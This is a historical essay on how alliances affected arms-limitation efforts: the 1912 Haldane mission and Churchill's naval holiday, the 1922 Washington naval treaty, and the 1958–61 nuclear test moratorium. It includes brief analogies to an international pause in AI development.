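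### The Haldane mission

Albert Ballin, who ran a Hamburg shipping line, and Ernest Cassel, a London financier, opened the talks. In January 1912 Cassel carried a memorandum from British ministers to Berlin. According to Kris Yotam wiki's *Haldane Mission*, the ministers asked Germany to recognize British naval superiority and not to enlarge its building program, and preferably to slow it down. In return they offered help with German colonial ambitions and a mutual promise to stay out of aggressive combinations. They did not know that Berlin had already drafted a new navy law, the Novelle, which would enlarge the program. The Germans invited a minister for talks, and the cabinet sent Richard Haldane, the secretary of war.

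On February 8 Haldane told the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, that Britain had no secret military treaties, but that Germany could not count on British neutrality if it attacked France. He also said that Britain would lay down two ships for every extra one Germany built. The next day Haldane met Kaiser Wilhelm II and Tirpitz. The draft law provided for three additional battleships over six years. Tirpitz refused to give them up and offered only to delay the start of the first from 1912 to 1913. Since nobody expected to agree on a ratio between the fleets, the three men considered leaving ships out of the treaty. Under this plan, the two governments would sign a political agreement, and the Kaiser would then announce that it had changed his mind about the pace of building. The Kaiser gave Haldane a copy of the draft law, and Haldane put it in his pocket without reading it.

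The political agreement proved harder to reach. Bethmann proposed that if either country became entangled in a war, the other would observe benevolent neutrality. Existing treaties would take precedence, and neither country could make new ones that prevented it from staying neutral. Although the terms were the same for both countries, they favored Germany, which could go on honoring its treaty with Austria-Hungary. Britain had only an understanding with France and would have had to stand aside. If Austria went to war with Russia, Germany would support Austria, France would have to support Russia, and Britain could not help France or Russia.

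Haldane and Bethmann redrafted the text so that each country would promise only not to make an unprovoked attack on the other or join any combination for that purpose. *The Naval Question in Anglo-German Relations, 1912–1914* (Langhorne, 1971) describes the Admiralty's genuine shock when it read the draft law and found a much larger expansion than it had expected, including submarines, small craft and men as well as battleships.

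In March the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, offered a version of the weaker wording. Britain would promise to "neither make, nor join in, any unprovoked attack upon Germany" and declare that it belonged to no agreement with that aim (The Spectator, 1915). Count Metternich, the German ambassador, also wanted a promise of benevolent neutrality if war was forced upon Germany. Grey declined. Almost any government can claim that a war was forced upon it, and the British expected Germany to do so. On March 18 Bethmann rejected the British wording as "worthless to our purpose" (Langhorne). Metternich explained that Bethmann could recommend giving up the essential parts of the naval law only in return for a far-reaching pledge, and admitted that this meant a guarantee of absolute neutrality.

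British officials worried throughout about how France and Russia would react. In February Sir Arthur Nicolson, the senior official at the Foreign Office, feared a formula that "might cause umbrage and possibly suspicion to Russia and especially to France." By July he was writing that he devoted all his efforts to preventing any understanding. *Diplomacy of 1912*, a 1915 report in the New Zealand newspaper Dominion, also attributes Grey's refusal to fear for Britain's existing friendships. While in Berlin, Haldane made sure to brief the French ambassador there.

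The failure drew Britain closer to France. During 1912 Britain moved ships from the Mediterranean to the North Sea, while France moved its main northern fleet to the Mediterranean. This left France's Atlantic coast dependent on British protection. In November Grey put in writing that if either country had grave reason to expect an unprovoked attack, the two would discuss acting together and consider their general staffs' plans. They still had no alliance, but Britain would now have been breaking faith if it had let Germany attack the undefended French coast. Glenn Snyder observes that France got this firmer commitment because it depended on Britain less than Britain depended on it. France was the more dependent partner in its alliance with Russia, so there it had to increase its own commitment instead.

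### Churchill's naval holiday

On the day Bethmann rejected Grey's wording, Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, proposed a simpler approach to the House of Commons, in which Britain would tie its shipbuilding to Germany's (Hansard, *Navy Estimates 1912-13*). Britain would keep 60 percent more dreadnoughts than Germany, or sixteen for every ten. Germany's existing law provided for two new capital ships a year, and Churchill planned to answer with four and three in alternate years. Britain would build two more ships for each one Germany added to that program, and Churchill expected Germany to add two.

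He then suggested that both countries "take a holiday" in 1913. Germany would drop the three ships he expected it to begin that year, and Britain would drop five. No treaty or bargaining would be necessary, since Britain normally waited for Germany to start its ships before starting its own. The table shows the totals for his programs over the six years.

| German program, 1912–1917 | German ships | British ships | British ships per ten German |
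|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | 12 | 21 | 17.5 |
| Two additional ships | 14 | 25 | 17.9 |
| Three additional ships | 15 | 27 | 18.0 |
| Two additional ships, with a holiday in 1913 | 11 | 20 | 18.2 |

The holiday was close to neutral if only new ships are counted. Germany's ratio would have worsened very slightly, but Germany would have finished nine ships behind instead of eleven and saved more than £6 million. A pause would also, however, have prolonged Britain's advantage in older ships. Churchill told the Commons that Britain could accept a margin as low as 60 percent only because it had so many good pre-dreadnought battleships, and that every extra German dreadnought hastened those ships' decline. This gave the Germans some reason for their persistent suspicion, reported by the British ambassador in Berlin, that Churchill had a hidden motive.

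Churchill repeated the offer twice in 1913, according to Maurer. In March he proposed dropping four ships that Britain was due to start in 1914 if Germany dropped or delayed two. In an October speech in Manchester, he put the savings over three years at £12 million for Britain and £6 million for Germany. Berlin never negotiated on any of the offers. The Kaiser replied to the first offer that such an arrangement "would only be possible between allies." The German government later said that it had received no formal proposal, and privately asked London to stop mentioning the subject in public. Tirpitz told a Reichstag committee in February 1914 that Germany would reject a formal proposal too.

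The Germans had several reasons for refusing. The Kaiser regarded the size of his fleet as his own affair, and Tirpitz had devoted his career to it. A pause might have put shipyard workers out of work, though it might also have been popular. The Social Democrats, who opposed naval increases, had become the largest party in the Reichstag in 1912, and Tirpitz complained the following year that taxes and the general wish for an understanding with Britain would "pave the way for Churchill's plans". Bethmann and the treasury wanted to spend less on the navy, but they could not overrule Tirpitz while the Kaiser supported him. A British naval attaché, cited by Langhorne, thought the government might have liked the money for a new insurance scheme but could not go back on a fleet whose size and completion date were fixed by law. He warned that further offers would only help the navy's supporters.

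Partners complicated even this simple scheme. Canada had proposed to contribute capital ships, and in June 1913 it was unclear whether Britain would build three more in their place. The German foreign secretary and chancellor both protested. A British offer to match Germany ship for ship, or at any fixed rate, meant less if the dominions could add ships of their own.

Churchill tried once more in the spring of 1914, when a British squadron was due to visit the German port of Kiel. He wanted to go with it and discuss the naval holiday, as well as a limit on the size of ships, smaller fleets in home waters, and mutual inspections to reduce the need for spying. Grey stopped him and suggested that naval attachés should talk first. Churchill did not expect an agreement, but he thought a German refusal would help him defend naval spending against members of his own party. 1914-1918-online dismisses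 all talk of naval holidays after early 1912 as propaganda. That seems too harsh, because Churchill could have meant the offer and still seen a use for its rejection. Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in 1913, reported that Churchill meant the plan seriously.

### How much the Entente had to do with it

The strongest evidence for the alliance explanation is which concessions Britain was willing to make. The cabinet offered colonial concessions from the start, and the two governments kept negotiating over Africa and the Baghdad Railway after the naval talks failed, reaching a draft treaty just before the war. Concessions in Africa did little harm to France and Russia. Britain refused to promise neutrality, which would have harmed them greatly, even when Metternich tied it to the naval reductions that Britain most wanted.

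Britain might have refused the pledge even without the Entente, though. Haldane told Bethmann that an island could not let Germany take the French Channel ports, which would have been true even if Britain and France had been on bad terms. Grey also liked to keep his options open and had avoided giving France an unlimited guarantee, as his biographer T. G. Otte notes in the Kris Yotam wiki's survey of historians. Snyder nevertheless attributes Grey's caution to a fear of being abandoned, and Nicolson's letters support that reading. Fear of losing France as a friend and fear of seeing it conquered were both reasons to refuse, and historians cannot clearly separate the two from the documents.

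The main rival explanation is that Tirpitz would have wrecked any agreement that reduced his fleet, so the Entente hardly mattered. 1914-1918-online says that he had an effective veto and that the talks "never stood a chance". This is convincing for the naval holiday, because Churchill asked for no promise about France or Russia and Berlin still refused. In the terms of the previous section's models, Tirpitz seems to have preferred a joint race to a joint pause, since he credited the German navy law with improving relations with Britain, and no amount of trust produces a pause with someone who has that preference.

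The evidence for early 1912 is less clear. Bethmann and the Kaiser appear to have been willing to cut the new naval law in exchange for neutrality, despite Tirpitz's protests, so there may have been a bargain that Britain was unable to accept. The thesis *Anglo-German Relations Prior to the Great War* also disputes the common view that Bethmann never stopped demanding absolute neutrality. If that is right, the two sides were closer than the British later claimed. But the softer German clause, which called for British neutrality if war were forced upon Germany, did not settle who would decide whether it had been forced.

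Niall Ferguson argues that Britain refused Germany's terms because it was already winning the naval race. The shipbuilding figures support him: Britain entered the war with 45 dreadnoughts built or under construction and Germany with 26. A government that can stay ahead by spending money has little reason to make foreign policy concessions in return for restraint. But the Liberal cabinet wanted that money for social programs, which is why Haldane went to Berlin. Britain's lead explains why it would not make large concessions, but not why it found colonial concessions acceptable and neutrality unacceptable.

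British officials' own explanation was that Germany was using the talks to split the Entente. Sir Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office wrote in 1913 that parting Britain from France and Russia was "the real German policy". Crowe distrusted almost everything Germany did, but a neutrality treaty would have had that effect whatever Bethmann intended, and the historian E. L. Woodward also saw a plan to break up the Anglo-French side of the Entente. This explanation is largely compatible with the alliance explanation, because if Germany wanted to separate Britain from its friends more than it wanted fewer ships, the negotiation was about the blocs.

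The Entente therefore hindered agreement mainly when a limit on ships was tied to a promise about war, and much less when Churchill offered the limit by itself. An AI pause would face the same difficulty if Beijing made it conditional on Washington loosening its ties with Japan or Taiwan, or if Washington asked for something similar in return.

By 1913 the race had begun to ease without an agreement. The Spectator reported that Churchill told Parliament in March that the two governments were in practical agreement about relative naval strength, which he called an independent coincidence of opinion, not a bargain. The British naval attaché in Berlin thought that Tirpitz's party was losing influence, according to *Britannia Victorious?* (Seligmann, 2024). By the spring of 1914 Tirpitz had concluded that building still more ships would only help Churchill keep Britain ahead. Britain's determination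 to outbuild Germany seems to have slowed the race more than any proposal to pause it, though at considerable expense and with no effect on the alliances.

### Allies and the offensive in 1914

Those alliances had meanwhile tightened on the continent. Christensen and Snyder would expect this of states that believed in quick conquest, and their argument relies heavily on events between 1911 and 1914.

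Germany planned to defeat France quickly before turning its army east against Russia. Few German troops would face Russia in the first weeks, so Germany needed Austria-Hungary's army intact and had to take risks to protect it. Russia had given France only lukewarm support over Morocco in 1911, and French leaders decided that being deserted in the next crisis was a greater danger than being pulled into a Balkan war. When Austria mobilized part of its army in November 1912, the French prime minister, Raymond Poincaré, told the Russian ambassador that if Russia went to war, France would too. The French defense minister even scolded the Russian military attaché for his government's weak response.

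Russia is the best test because it could have stayed back. In 1910 its generals resisted French requests for an early attack on Germany and wanted to finish mobilizing first. They later realized that Germany would almost certainly attack France first, which should have made waiting more attractive. Instead they feared that France would collapse within weeks and leave them to fight alone. In August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before its army and supply trains were ready. Germany moved two army corps away from the western front, which may have helped France slightly. It also destroyed a Russian army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg.

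Stalin faced a similar choice in 1939 but decided the opposite way. Germany again seemed likely to fight France first, and the Soviet Union again had reason to delay until its army was stronger. But Stalin believed that France and Britain could hold out for a long time, and one of his generals had returned from the Spanish Civil War convinced that massed tank attacks would fail. He stood aside, expecting the others to exhaust themselves. When France fell in 1940, he asked his colleagues, "Couldn't they put up any resistance at all?" Christensen and Snyder reject ideology as the explanation, because the Tsar's government had also disliked republican France but had allied with it anyway. They are less sure whether people in the 1930s avoided firm commitments because they blamed tight alliances for the First World War. They found little evidence of this, though they did not search thoroughly.

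Later scholars have attacked the idea that allies dragged one another into war in 1914. The political scientist Dominic Tierney has questioned whether chain-ganging causes wars to break out, and the historian Marc Trachtenberg has argued that leaders in July 1914 understood that mobilizing meant war and did not simply lose control. Jarausch (1969), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, quotes Bethmann admitting in 1918 that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war." This supports the critics, because a government that prefers war now to war later is not being dragged into it by an ally. The French record of 1912 also supports them, since Poincaré and his defense minister were at least as ready to confront Austria as the Russians were.

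The criticism weakens the claim that a reckless ally pulled unwilling partners into war more than it weakens the claim about dependence. French and Russian planners came to believe that neither country would survive long without the other, and they changed their commitments and war plans accordingly. Governments in that position would have seen a British promise of neutrality as the loss of an army and a navy just when they expected to need them.

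The account is least helpful on Britain, the power actually discussing a pause. Christensen and Snyder treat Britain as the exception of 1914. The Channel gave it time to wait, it initially planned to send only about four divisions to France, and it hoped that the French and Russian armies would do most of the fighting. Belief in a quick, decisive offensive had bound Britain to its partners less than it had bound the other powers to theirs, yet Britain still would not promise Germany that it would stay neutral.

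## The Washington naval treaty: ending an alliance to stop a building race

Britain had refused to make Germany a promise that might have lost it the friendship of France and Russia. A decade later, it gave up a formal ally as part of a deal to stop building battleships. The deal was made at the Washington Conference, which met from November 1921 to February 1922. It paused the construction of capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and a later treaty extended the pause to the end of 1936.

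The competitors this time had fought on the same side in the First World War. The United States had begun a program of 156 warships in 1916, and fifteen of its sixteen capital ships were still under construction in the autumn of 1921. Japan planned an "eight-eight" fleet of eight battleships and eight battle cruisers. Britain had laid down no capital ships since 1916, but in March 1921 its cabinet approved money to start four giant battle cruisers. Thomas Buckley's essay in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer 1994) cites an estimate that these plans would have brought the three countries' capital ship tonnage to a ratio of 10 for the United States, 11 for Britain and 9 for Japan by 1928.

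### An alliance without an enemy

Britain and Japan had been allies since 1902, first against Russia and then against Germany. By 1921 Germany had lost its fleet and civil war had ravaged Russia, and the alliance was due to expire. The General Board, a group of senior officers who advised the US navy secretary, thought that if the alliance continued, it could only be directed against the United States. The board wanted a fleet equal to Britain's and twice the size of Japan's. If Britain and Japan remained allies, it wanted a fleet equal to their two fleets combined.

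American war planners were less alarmed. William Braisted explains in his chapter in Goldstein and Maurer that they thought Britain unlikely to help Japan in a war against the United States, but "practically certain" that Japan would join a war between the United States and Britain. In that case, the planners would have concentrated the fleet in the Atlantic and left only enough ships in the Pacific to keep Japan from controlling its eastern half.

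The leaders of Britain and its dominions debated the alliance in London in the summer of 1921. Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, warned that ending it might "turn a faithful friend into a very formidable enemy". Lord Curzon, the foreign secretary, believed it helped Britain restrain Japan. Canada feared entrapment and opposed renewal, because if Britain were drawn into a war between Japan and the United States, Canada could face American retaliation. Australia and New Zealand cared more about staying on good terms with Japan. The Foreign Office had advised keeping the alliance at least until all three naval powers could settle their differences in the Pacific.

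### A promise to consult

On the eve of the conference, Balfour, who led the British delegation, offered the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, a three-way agreement to replace the alliance. A Foreign Office paper had already noted that without the alliance's military clauses such an agreement would be "merely a declaration of policy". This appealed to the Americans, who had refused to join the League of Nations and wanted no new obligations.

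With France added, the proposal became the Four-Power Treaty of December 13, 1921. The signatories promised to respect one another's island possessions in the Pacific, to hold a joint conference if a dispute arose over them, and to consult if another power threatened them. *Directory and Chronicle 1927* (1927) reports that Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, one of the American delegates, said the agreement would last ten years and the alliance would end once all four countries had ratified the treaty. According to UK Parliament's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Japan, and the United States* (1921), the treaty came into force on August 17, 1923.

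The end of the Anglo-Japanese alliance greatly changed how Americans could read the proposed naval ratios. The conference settled on capital ship limits of 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan. Had the alliance survived, the two allies could have had 840,000 tons between them, 1.6 times the American total. Without it, the United States could compare itself with each navy separately, equaling Britain and leading Japan five to three.

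In the Senate, Lodge scheduled the vote on the Four-Power Treaty first and said that it had to be ratified before the naval treaty. Opponents suspected that its consultation clause hid a new alliance, and President Warren Harding reluctantly accepted a reservation stating that the treaty created no alliance. The naval treaty then passed with one vote against it.

### The limits on ships and bases

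Hughes had announced the naval plan on the conference's opening day, November 12. The encyclopedia entry *Washington Naval Conference* describes his call for a ten-year freeze and the scrapping of 1.8 million tons of ships, many of which he named. He proposed a ratio of 10 to 10 to 6 for the United States, Britain and Japan.

Japan's navy had long insisted on a ratio of 10 to 7 between the American fleet and its own. Its planners believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need to be at least 50 percent stronger than the defender. The American fleet would be 43 percent stronger than Japan's at 10 to 7 and 67 percent stronger at 10 to 6, so Japanese officers thought the difference between the two ratios could decide a war.

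Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and chief Japanese delegate, accepted a ratio of 6 to America's 10 in exchange for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases in much of the Pacific. The freeze covered the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong and Japan's outlying islands, including Formosa (now Taiwan). It did not cover Hawaii, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand or Japan's main islands. An American fleet would have to travel 7,000 miles to the Philippines without a major base there. Kato thought this mattered more than a slightly higher ratio.

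The text of the Five-Power Treaty, signed on February 6, 1922 and printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), set these limits:

| | Capital ships kept at first | Capital ship limit (tons) | Aircraft carrier limit (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
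| France | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The capital ship figures were ceilings for replacing old ships, so a navy could start above or below its ceiling. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of all their other capital ships, finished or not. Of its fifteen unfinished ships, the United States completed two, converted two into aircraft carriers and scrapped eleven. Japan abandoned the rest of its eight-eight program, including the battleships Tosa and Kaga, which were due to be completed in 1922. Britain canceled its four battle cruisers.

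Japan kept the Mutsu, a battleship it had rushed to finish so that the conference would have to accept it. To compensate, the United States and Britain allowed themselves two more modern ships each, and Britain's were entirely new. John Maurer's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer suggests that a year's delay would have made the bargain much harder to reach, because many more ships would have been nearly finished.

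### Compliance without inspectors

The treaty provided for no inspections, but governments could check its main limits because capital ships were few, took years to build and were almost impossible to hide. It also listed by name every ship each navy could keep, so an extra one would have been an obvious violation.

The treaty set a timetable for scrapping ships. Within six months of it taking effect, each government had to remove or destroy a condemned ship's guns, ammunition, fire-control equipment and other essentials. Within eighteen months, it had to sink the ship, break it up or convert it permanently into a target. Before replacing an old ship, a government had to tell the others the dates it authorized the new one and laid the keel, as well as the ship's tonnage, length, beam and draft. Rivals could use those dimensions to roughly check the declared tonnage.

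The delegates worried about some forms of cheating. George Pearce of Australia feared that a country might build large cruisers and call them aircraft carriers, but a British admiral assured him that this would be flagrant and easy to detect. Smaller violations, such as a ship somewhat heavier than declared, were harder to prove. Buckley considers the lack of verification a weakness, though he finds that most of the serious breaches came in the 1930s.

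### Cruisers, submarines and aircraft

Hughes wanted to apply the same ratios to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France, angry at being limited to the same battleship tonnage as Italy, accepted that limit only if the number of smaller ships remained unlimited. This suited Britain, which wanted many cruisers to protect its trade routes. The treaty therefore limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but let each navy build as many as it liked.

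Britain and Japan soon began large cruiser programs. At a conference in Geneva in 1927, Britain said it needed fifty to seventy cruisers, which the Americans thought absurd at a meeting about disarmament. The talks collapsed, and in 1929 Congress authorized fifteen cruisers for the US Navy. Japan also built large, fast submarines to wear down an American fleet on its way across the Pacific.

The treaty also left room to build aircraft carriers. According to the U.S. Navy's account of the treaty, navies had used most of their battleship allowances but little of their carrier allowances. The two American battle cruisers that were not scrapped became the carriers Lexington and Saratoga. U.S. naval spending stayed at around $350 million a year through the 1920s, and Braisted suggests that money no longer needed for battleships went into carriers and naval aviation.

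The pause shifted part of the race from battleships to cruisers, but it still had value. Maurer argues that the cruiser race was much cheaper and less provocative than a battleship race would have been. A pause in AI could have a similar effect if it capped the largest training runs and left other ways of improving models unrestricted.

### Japan leaves

In 1930 the powers met again in London. All five agreed not to start any replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, although France and Italy kept some earlier building rights. The United States, Britain and Japan, but not France and Italy, also limited their smaller warships, and Japan obtained a higher ratio in these than in battleships.

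By then many Japanese officers wanted to be rid of the ratios. Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, who was not related to the navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, had fought the 60 percent figure throughout the Washington Conference. According to Sadao Asada's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer, he shouted in tears on the day Japan accepted it, "As far as I am concerned, war with America starts now." In 1923 he helped push through a new defense policy that named the United States as the chief hypothetical enemy and called a clash inevitable. Kato Tomosaburo, who had kept such officers in check, died that August, the month the treaty came into force.

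Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, and in 1934 it gave the two years' notice required to leave the Washington treaty. At a last conference in London, the Americans refused Japan's demand for parity. The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty in 1936 that restricted the size and guns of ships but set no ratios, and Japan stayed out. The Washington limits lapsed on December 31, 1936, and Japan then built the Yamato class of giant battleships.

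### Why the powers agreed

The most direct evidence that ending the Anglo-Japanese alliance made the pause possible is that Harding's government tied its acceptance of the naval treaty to it. Lodge arranged the Senate votes accordingly. After the Senate had rejected the League of Nations, it is hard to imagine it accepting naval parity with Britain while Britain was still allied to Japan.

The military argument for ending the alliance is weaker. Hughes rejected much of the General Board's advice. He set total tonnage at about half of what the board first recommended and allowed Japan a fleet 60 percent the size of the American one, where the board had wanted 50 percent. His government objected mainly that Japan was using the alliance to advance its interests in Asia. It did not expect the alliance to lead to war with Britain.

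All three powers had financial reasons to stop building. Congress seemed unlikely to pay for the full 1916 program, Japan was in recession, and Britain owed the United States a large war debt. Bruce Berkowitz, a critic of arms control whom Maurer quotes, thinks the treaty may have been irrelevant because governments would have stopped building anyway. But Britain was already short of money in 1919, and its attempts to negotiate naval limits failed twice that year. In early 1921 its cabinet reluctantly prepared to build, and Harding told a journalist before the conference that if the others wanted a race, the United States would join it. Most participants also expected an agreement that would let the Americans finish their 1916 ships, so tight budgets alone don't explain why the three governments accepted such a low limit.

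American codebreaking had a narrower effect. Herbert Yardley, whose bureau read Japan's diplomatic cables, described the work in *The American Black Chamber* (1931). In a telegram of November 28, Tokyo told its delegates to try for a ratio of 10 to 6.5 and, as a last resort, to accept 10 to 6 with a freeze on Pacific defenses. Knowing this, Hughes could safely refuse to compromise. But he had proposed 10 to 6 more than two weeks earlier, and Asada finds that Kato Tomosaburo decided at once that Japan would have to accept it. The intercepted cables may have lowered Japan's figure from 6.5 to 6, but they do not explain why anyone wanted a pause.

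Ending the alliance was therefore probably necessary for the treaty, at least to get it through the Senate, but it would not have been enough without the pressure on budgets. It was also a fairly easy concession for Britain, because the alliance's original enemies were gone and many British leaders preferred American friendship. Walt's theory predicts that an alliance will weaken when the threat behind it disappears. An AI bloc would be much harder to give up if it had been formed to counter a country that has to agree to the pause.

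### Japan without its ally

Some historians think Britain gave up too much. Corelli Barnett, as quoted by Maurer, called the conference "one of the major catastrophes of English history" and argued that Britain would have been safer renewing the alliance and building more ships. On this view, Britain lost its influence over Japan and left Japan isolated between two powers that increasingly acted together. Kato Kanji saw Japan's position that way. He was bitter that the British delegates sided with the Americans, and complained of "Anglo-American oppression".

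But the alliance had not restrained Japan very well. Japan had expanded in China and Siberia during the First World War, while it was still Britain's ally. In agreements made alongside the Washington treaties, it promised to return political control of Shandong to China and to withdraw its troops from Siberia. Asada's account suggests that the naval ratio angered Japanese officers more than the loss of the alliance did. Erik Goldstein thinks Britain and Japan might have gone to war in 1941 whatever had happened in Washington, and Maurer blames the change in Japanese policy mainly on the Great Depression and the conflict with Chinese nationalism.

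Buckley puts more of the blame on what governments did after 1922. Hughes had combined limits on ships with agreements about China and the Pacific, but at the later naval conferences American negotiators concentrated on ratios and avoided political commitments. The Four-Power Treaty had replaced a military alliance with a promise to consult, and the powers did little to strengthen that promise as relations with Japan grew worse.

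## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961 and the allies outside it

In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, then the only nuclear powers, stopped testing nuclear weapons while their diplomats negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. They announced their pauses separately and signed no agreement, and the moratorium lasted almost three years. Each side of the Cold War also had an ally that wanted its own bomb. France, a member of NATO, tested its first in February 1960, and China, then allied with the Soviet Union, was working on one.

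### A pause without a treaty

Public fear of radioactive fallout pushed governments toward a halt in testing. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the three powers carried out 231 tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. One American explosion in 1954 had a yield of 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb, and its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

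The Soviet Union announced at the end of March 1958 that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. That summer, scientists from both sides agreed in Geneva that a network of about 170 monitoring posts could detect most violations of a ban. The day after they finished, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to halt American tests for a year if the others did the same. He secured British participation by agreeing to give Prime Minister Harold Macmillan information about nuclear weapon design.

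All three countries hurried through more tests in September and October. The Soviet Union then exploded two small devices on November 1 and 3, after the Geneva talks had opened. It claimed the right to continue until it had matched the combined number of American and British tests since March. Eisenhower replied that the Soviet tests released him from his promise but he would keep to it "for the time being". Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, found no public evidence that the Soviet Union tested again before September 1961.

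The moratorium had no agreed text, so each government defined its own obligation. In August 1959 the Soviet Union promised not to test unless "the Western Powers" resumed testing, as the N.Z. Press Association's *Atom Tests* reported. France was a Western power but had not yet tested a bomb, so it was unclear whether a French test would count as resuming and end the Soviet pause.

### The French tests

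France tested four times in the Sahara between February 1960 and April 1961, and the Soviet Union kept to its pause throughout. But in March 1961 the Soviet delegate in Geneva, Semyon Tsarapkin, said that France could be testing on behalf of the United States and Britain, which he called a "division of labour" among allies.

Jacobson and Stein call the accusation blatantly false, taken literally. The French devices were too simple to interest American or British designers, and Soviet monitoring must have shown this. But they think Soviet leaders may have had broader and more reasonable worries. A French bomb would add to NATO's strength, later French tests might be harder to distinguish from ones useful to the Americans, and French success could make China more eager for a bomb.

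The Soviet Union responded unevenly to France's tests. After the fourth, on April 25, 1961, Moscow Radio condemned the explosion, but Tsarapkin did not mention it in Geneva. Observers quoted in *A-Test by France* (The Press, 1961) thought Moscow was holding back because it wanted French communists to support President Charles de Gaulle in a crisis over Algeria. Three weeks later, Tsarapkin threatened to leave the talks and resume testing if France or any other NATO member tested again. *Test Ban Talks* (The Press, 1961) reports that the American and British delegates denied helping France or receiving its results. France did not test again until November, when the Soviet Union had already been testing for two months.

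### Why the Soviet Union resumed testing

On August 28, 1961, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told President Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana that Soviet tests would begin on September 1. He complained that the Soviet Union was not testing while "the Western powers in the form of France are testing", and said people would call it foolish to ignore this. The Soviet note of the meeting, *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the President of Ghana* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1961), also records him saying that the country needed good weapons for its defense, followed by the crossed-out words "and for this it is necessary to improve its weapons".

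In its public announcement two days later, the Soviet government blamed the French tests and the tension over Germany. On September 7 Khrushchev gave India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, a longer list of reasons, recorded in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India* (1961). He mentioned France again, said that Western inspection amounted to espionage, and complained that the Soviet Union had carried out fewer tests than Britain, America and France. He also said the largest bomb in the series would be 20 megatons. On October 30 the Soviet Union exploded one later estimated at 58 megatons. Either the plan changed or he misled Nehru, so his private explanations deserve some of the same suspicion as his public ones.

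Khrushchev's earlier conversations suggest that the French tests did not determine the Soviet decision to resume testing. In June 1961, after all four French tests, he told President John F. Kennedy in Vienna that the Soviet Union would not resume testing until the United States did. On July 26 he told Kennedy's disarmament adviser, John McCloy, that Soviet scientists wanted tests for a 100-megaton bomb. He had answered them that the Americans might start testing "and thereby help us", according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961).

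American intelligence reached a similar view in the CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), an estimate dated September 7. It described growing military reasons to test, above all to develop missile defenses. Soviet leaders had probably expected the United States to resume first and take the blame. By July or August this looked unlikely, and they had to decide whether to resume first themselves.

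The estimate dated the decision to late July and attributed its timing to the Berlin crisis. Khrushchev was threatening to sign a peace treaty with East Germany that would end the Western powers' occupation rights in West Berlin. He had already put on a military air show, suspended troop cuts and increased the defense budget, but the West had not given way, and nuclear tests were a stronger threat. The estimate did not mention the French tests. It inferred Soviet motives from outside, within days of the announcement, but its account fits what Khrushchev had told McCloy.

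The Berlin crisis explains the timing of the Soviet tests better than the preparations for them. Experts cited by Jacobson and Stein thought the series had taken at least six months, and probably a year or more, to prepare. The work may have begun after May 1960, when a summit in Paris collapsed because the Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane. France had tested twice by then, which may have helped Soviet generals argue for getting ready. Khrushchev also told Nehru he had heard that West Germany was taking part in the Saharan tests. Soviet leaders particularly feared a West German bomb, so his concern about France was probably at least partly real.

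Still, the French tests seem to have been mainly a pretext for the Soviet Union to resume testing. The Soviet military wanted to test, and the Berlin crisis gave Khrushchev a reason to do it in the summer of 1961. Because the Americans had not tested first, the French tests were the only recent Western ones he could point to. If France had joined the pause, he would have lost that argument but would probably have resumed anyway.

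The pause was under pressure in Washington too. In February 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, urged Kennedy to resume testing unless negotiators reached agreement within sixty days. By July a Gallup poll showed more than two-to-one support for testing again. Kennedy held out. He did not order large-scale preparations either, because he expected them to become public and look like a decision to test. The Soviet government could prepare in secret. When Kennedy ordered underground tests on September 5, the United States was ready for only a minor series, and it did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

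### The treaty of 1963

Kennedy and Macmillan had made one more offer on September 3, 1961, a ban on tests in the atmosphere with no international inspection. Khrushchev rejected it six days later. The State Department's *September 1961* lists a telegram from Paris on the French "disassociation" from the proposal. In November the Soviet Union proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each country would monitor with its own equipment. It also proposed a moratorium on underground tests and insisted that France join the negotiations. The Western powers refused, partly because they wanted to be free to respond to the Soviet tests.

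Underground tests were the main obstacle to a complete ban. Governments could detect explosions in the atmosphere from a distance, but a small underground explosion and a small earthquake produce similar seismic signals. In January 1959 the United States told the Geneva conference that new data showed the two were even harder to tell apart than scientists had thought. Soviet delegates dismissed this as a diversion. They were right to challenge the figures, because the US Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Its work was so secret that the mistake wasn't discovered for years.

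If instruments could not show whether a signal came from a bomb, inspectors would have to visit the site. The United States at first wanted the right to 20 visits a year in the Soviet Union, and in July 1960 the Soviet Union offered three. Burr and Montford report that by early 1963 Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five, while Khrushchev had suggested two or three.

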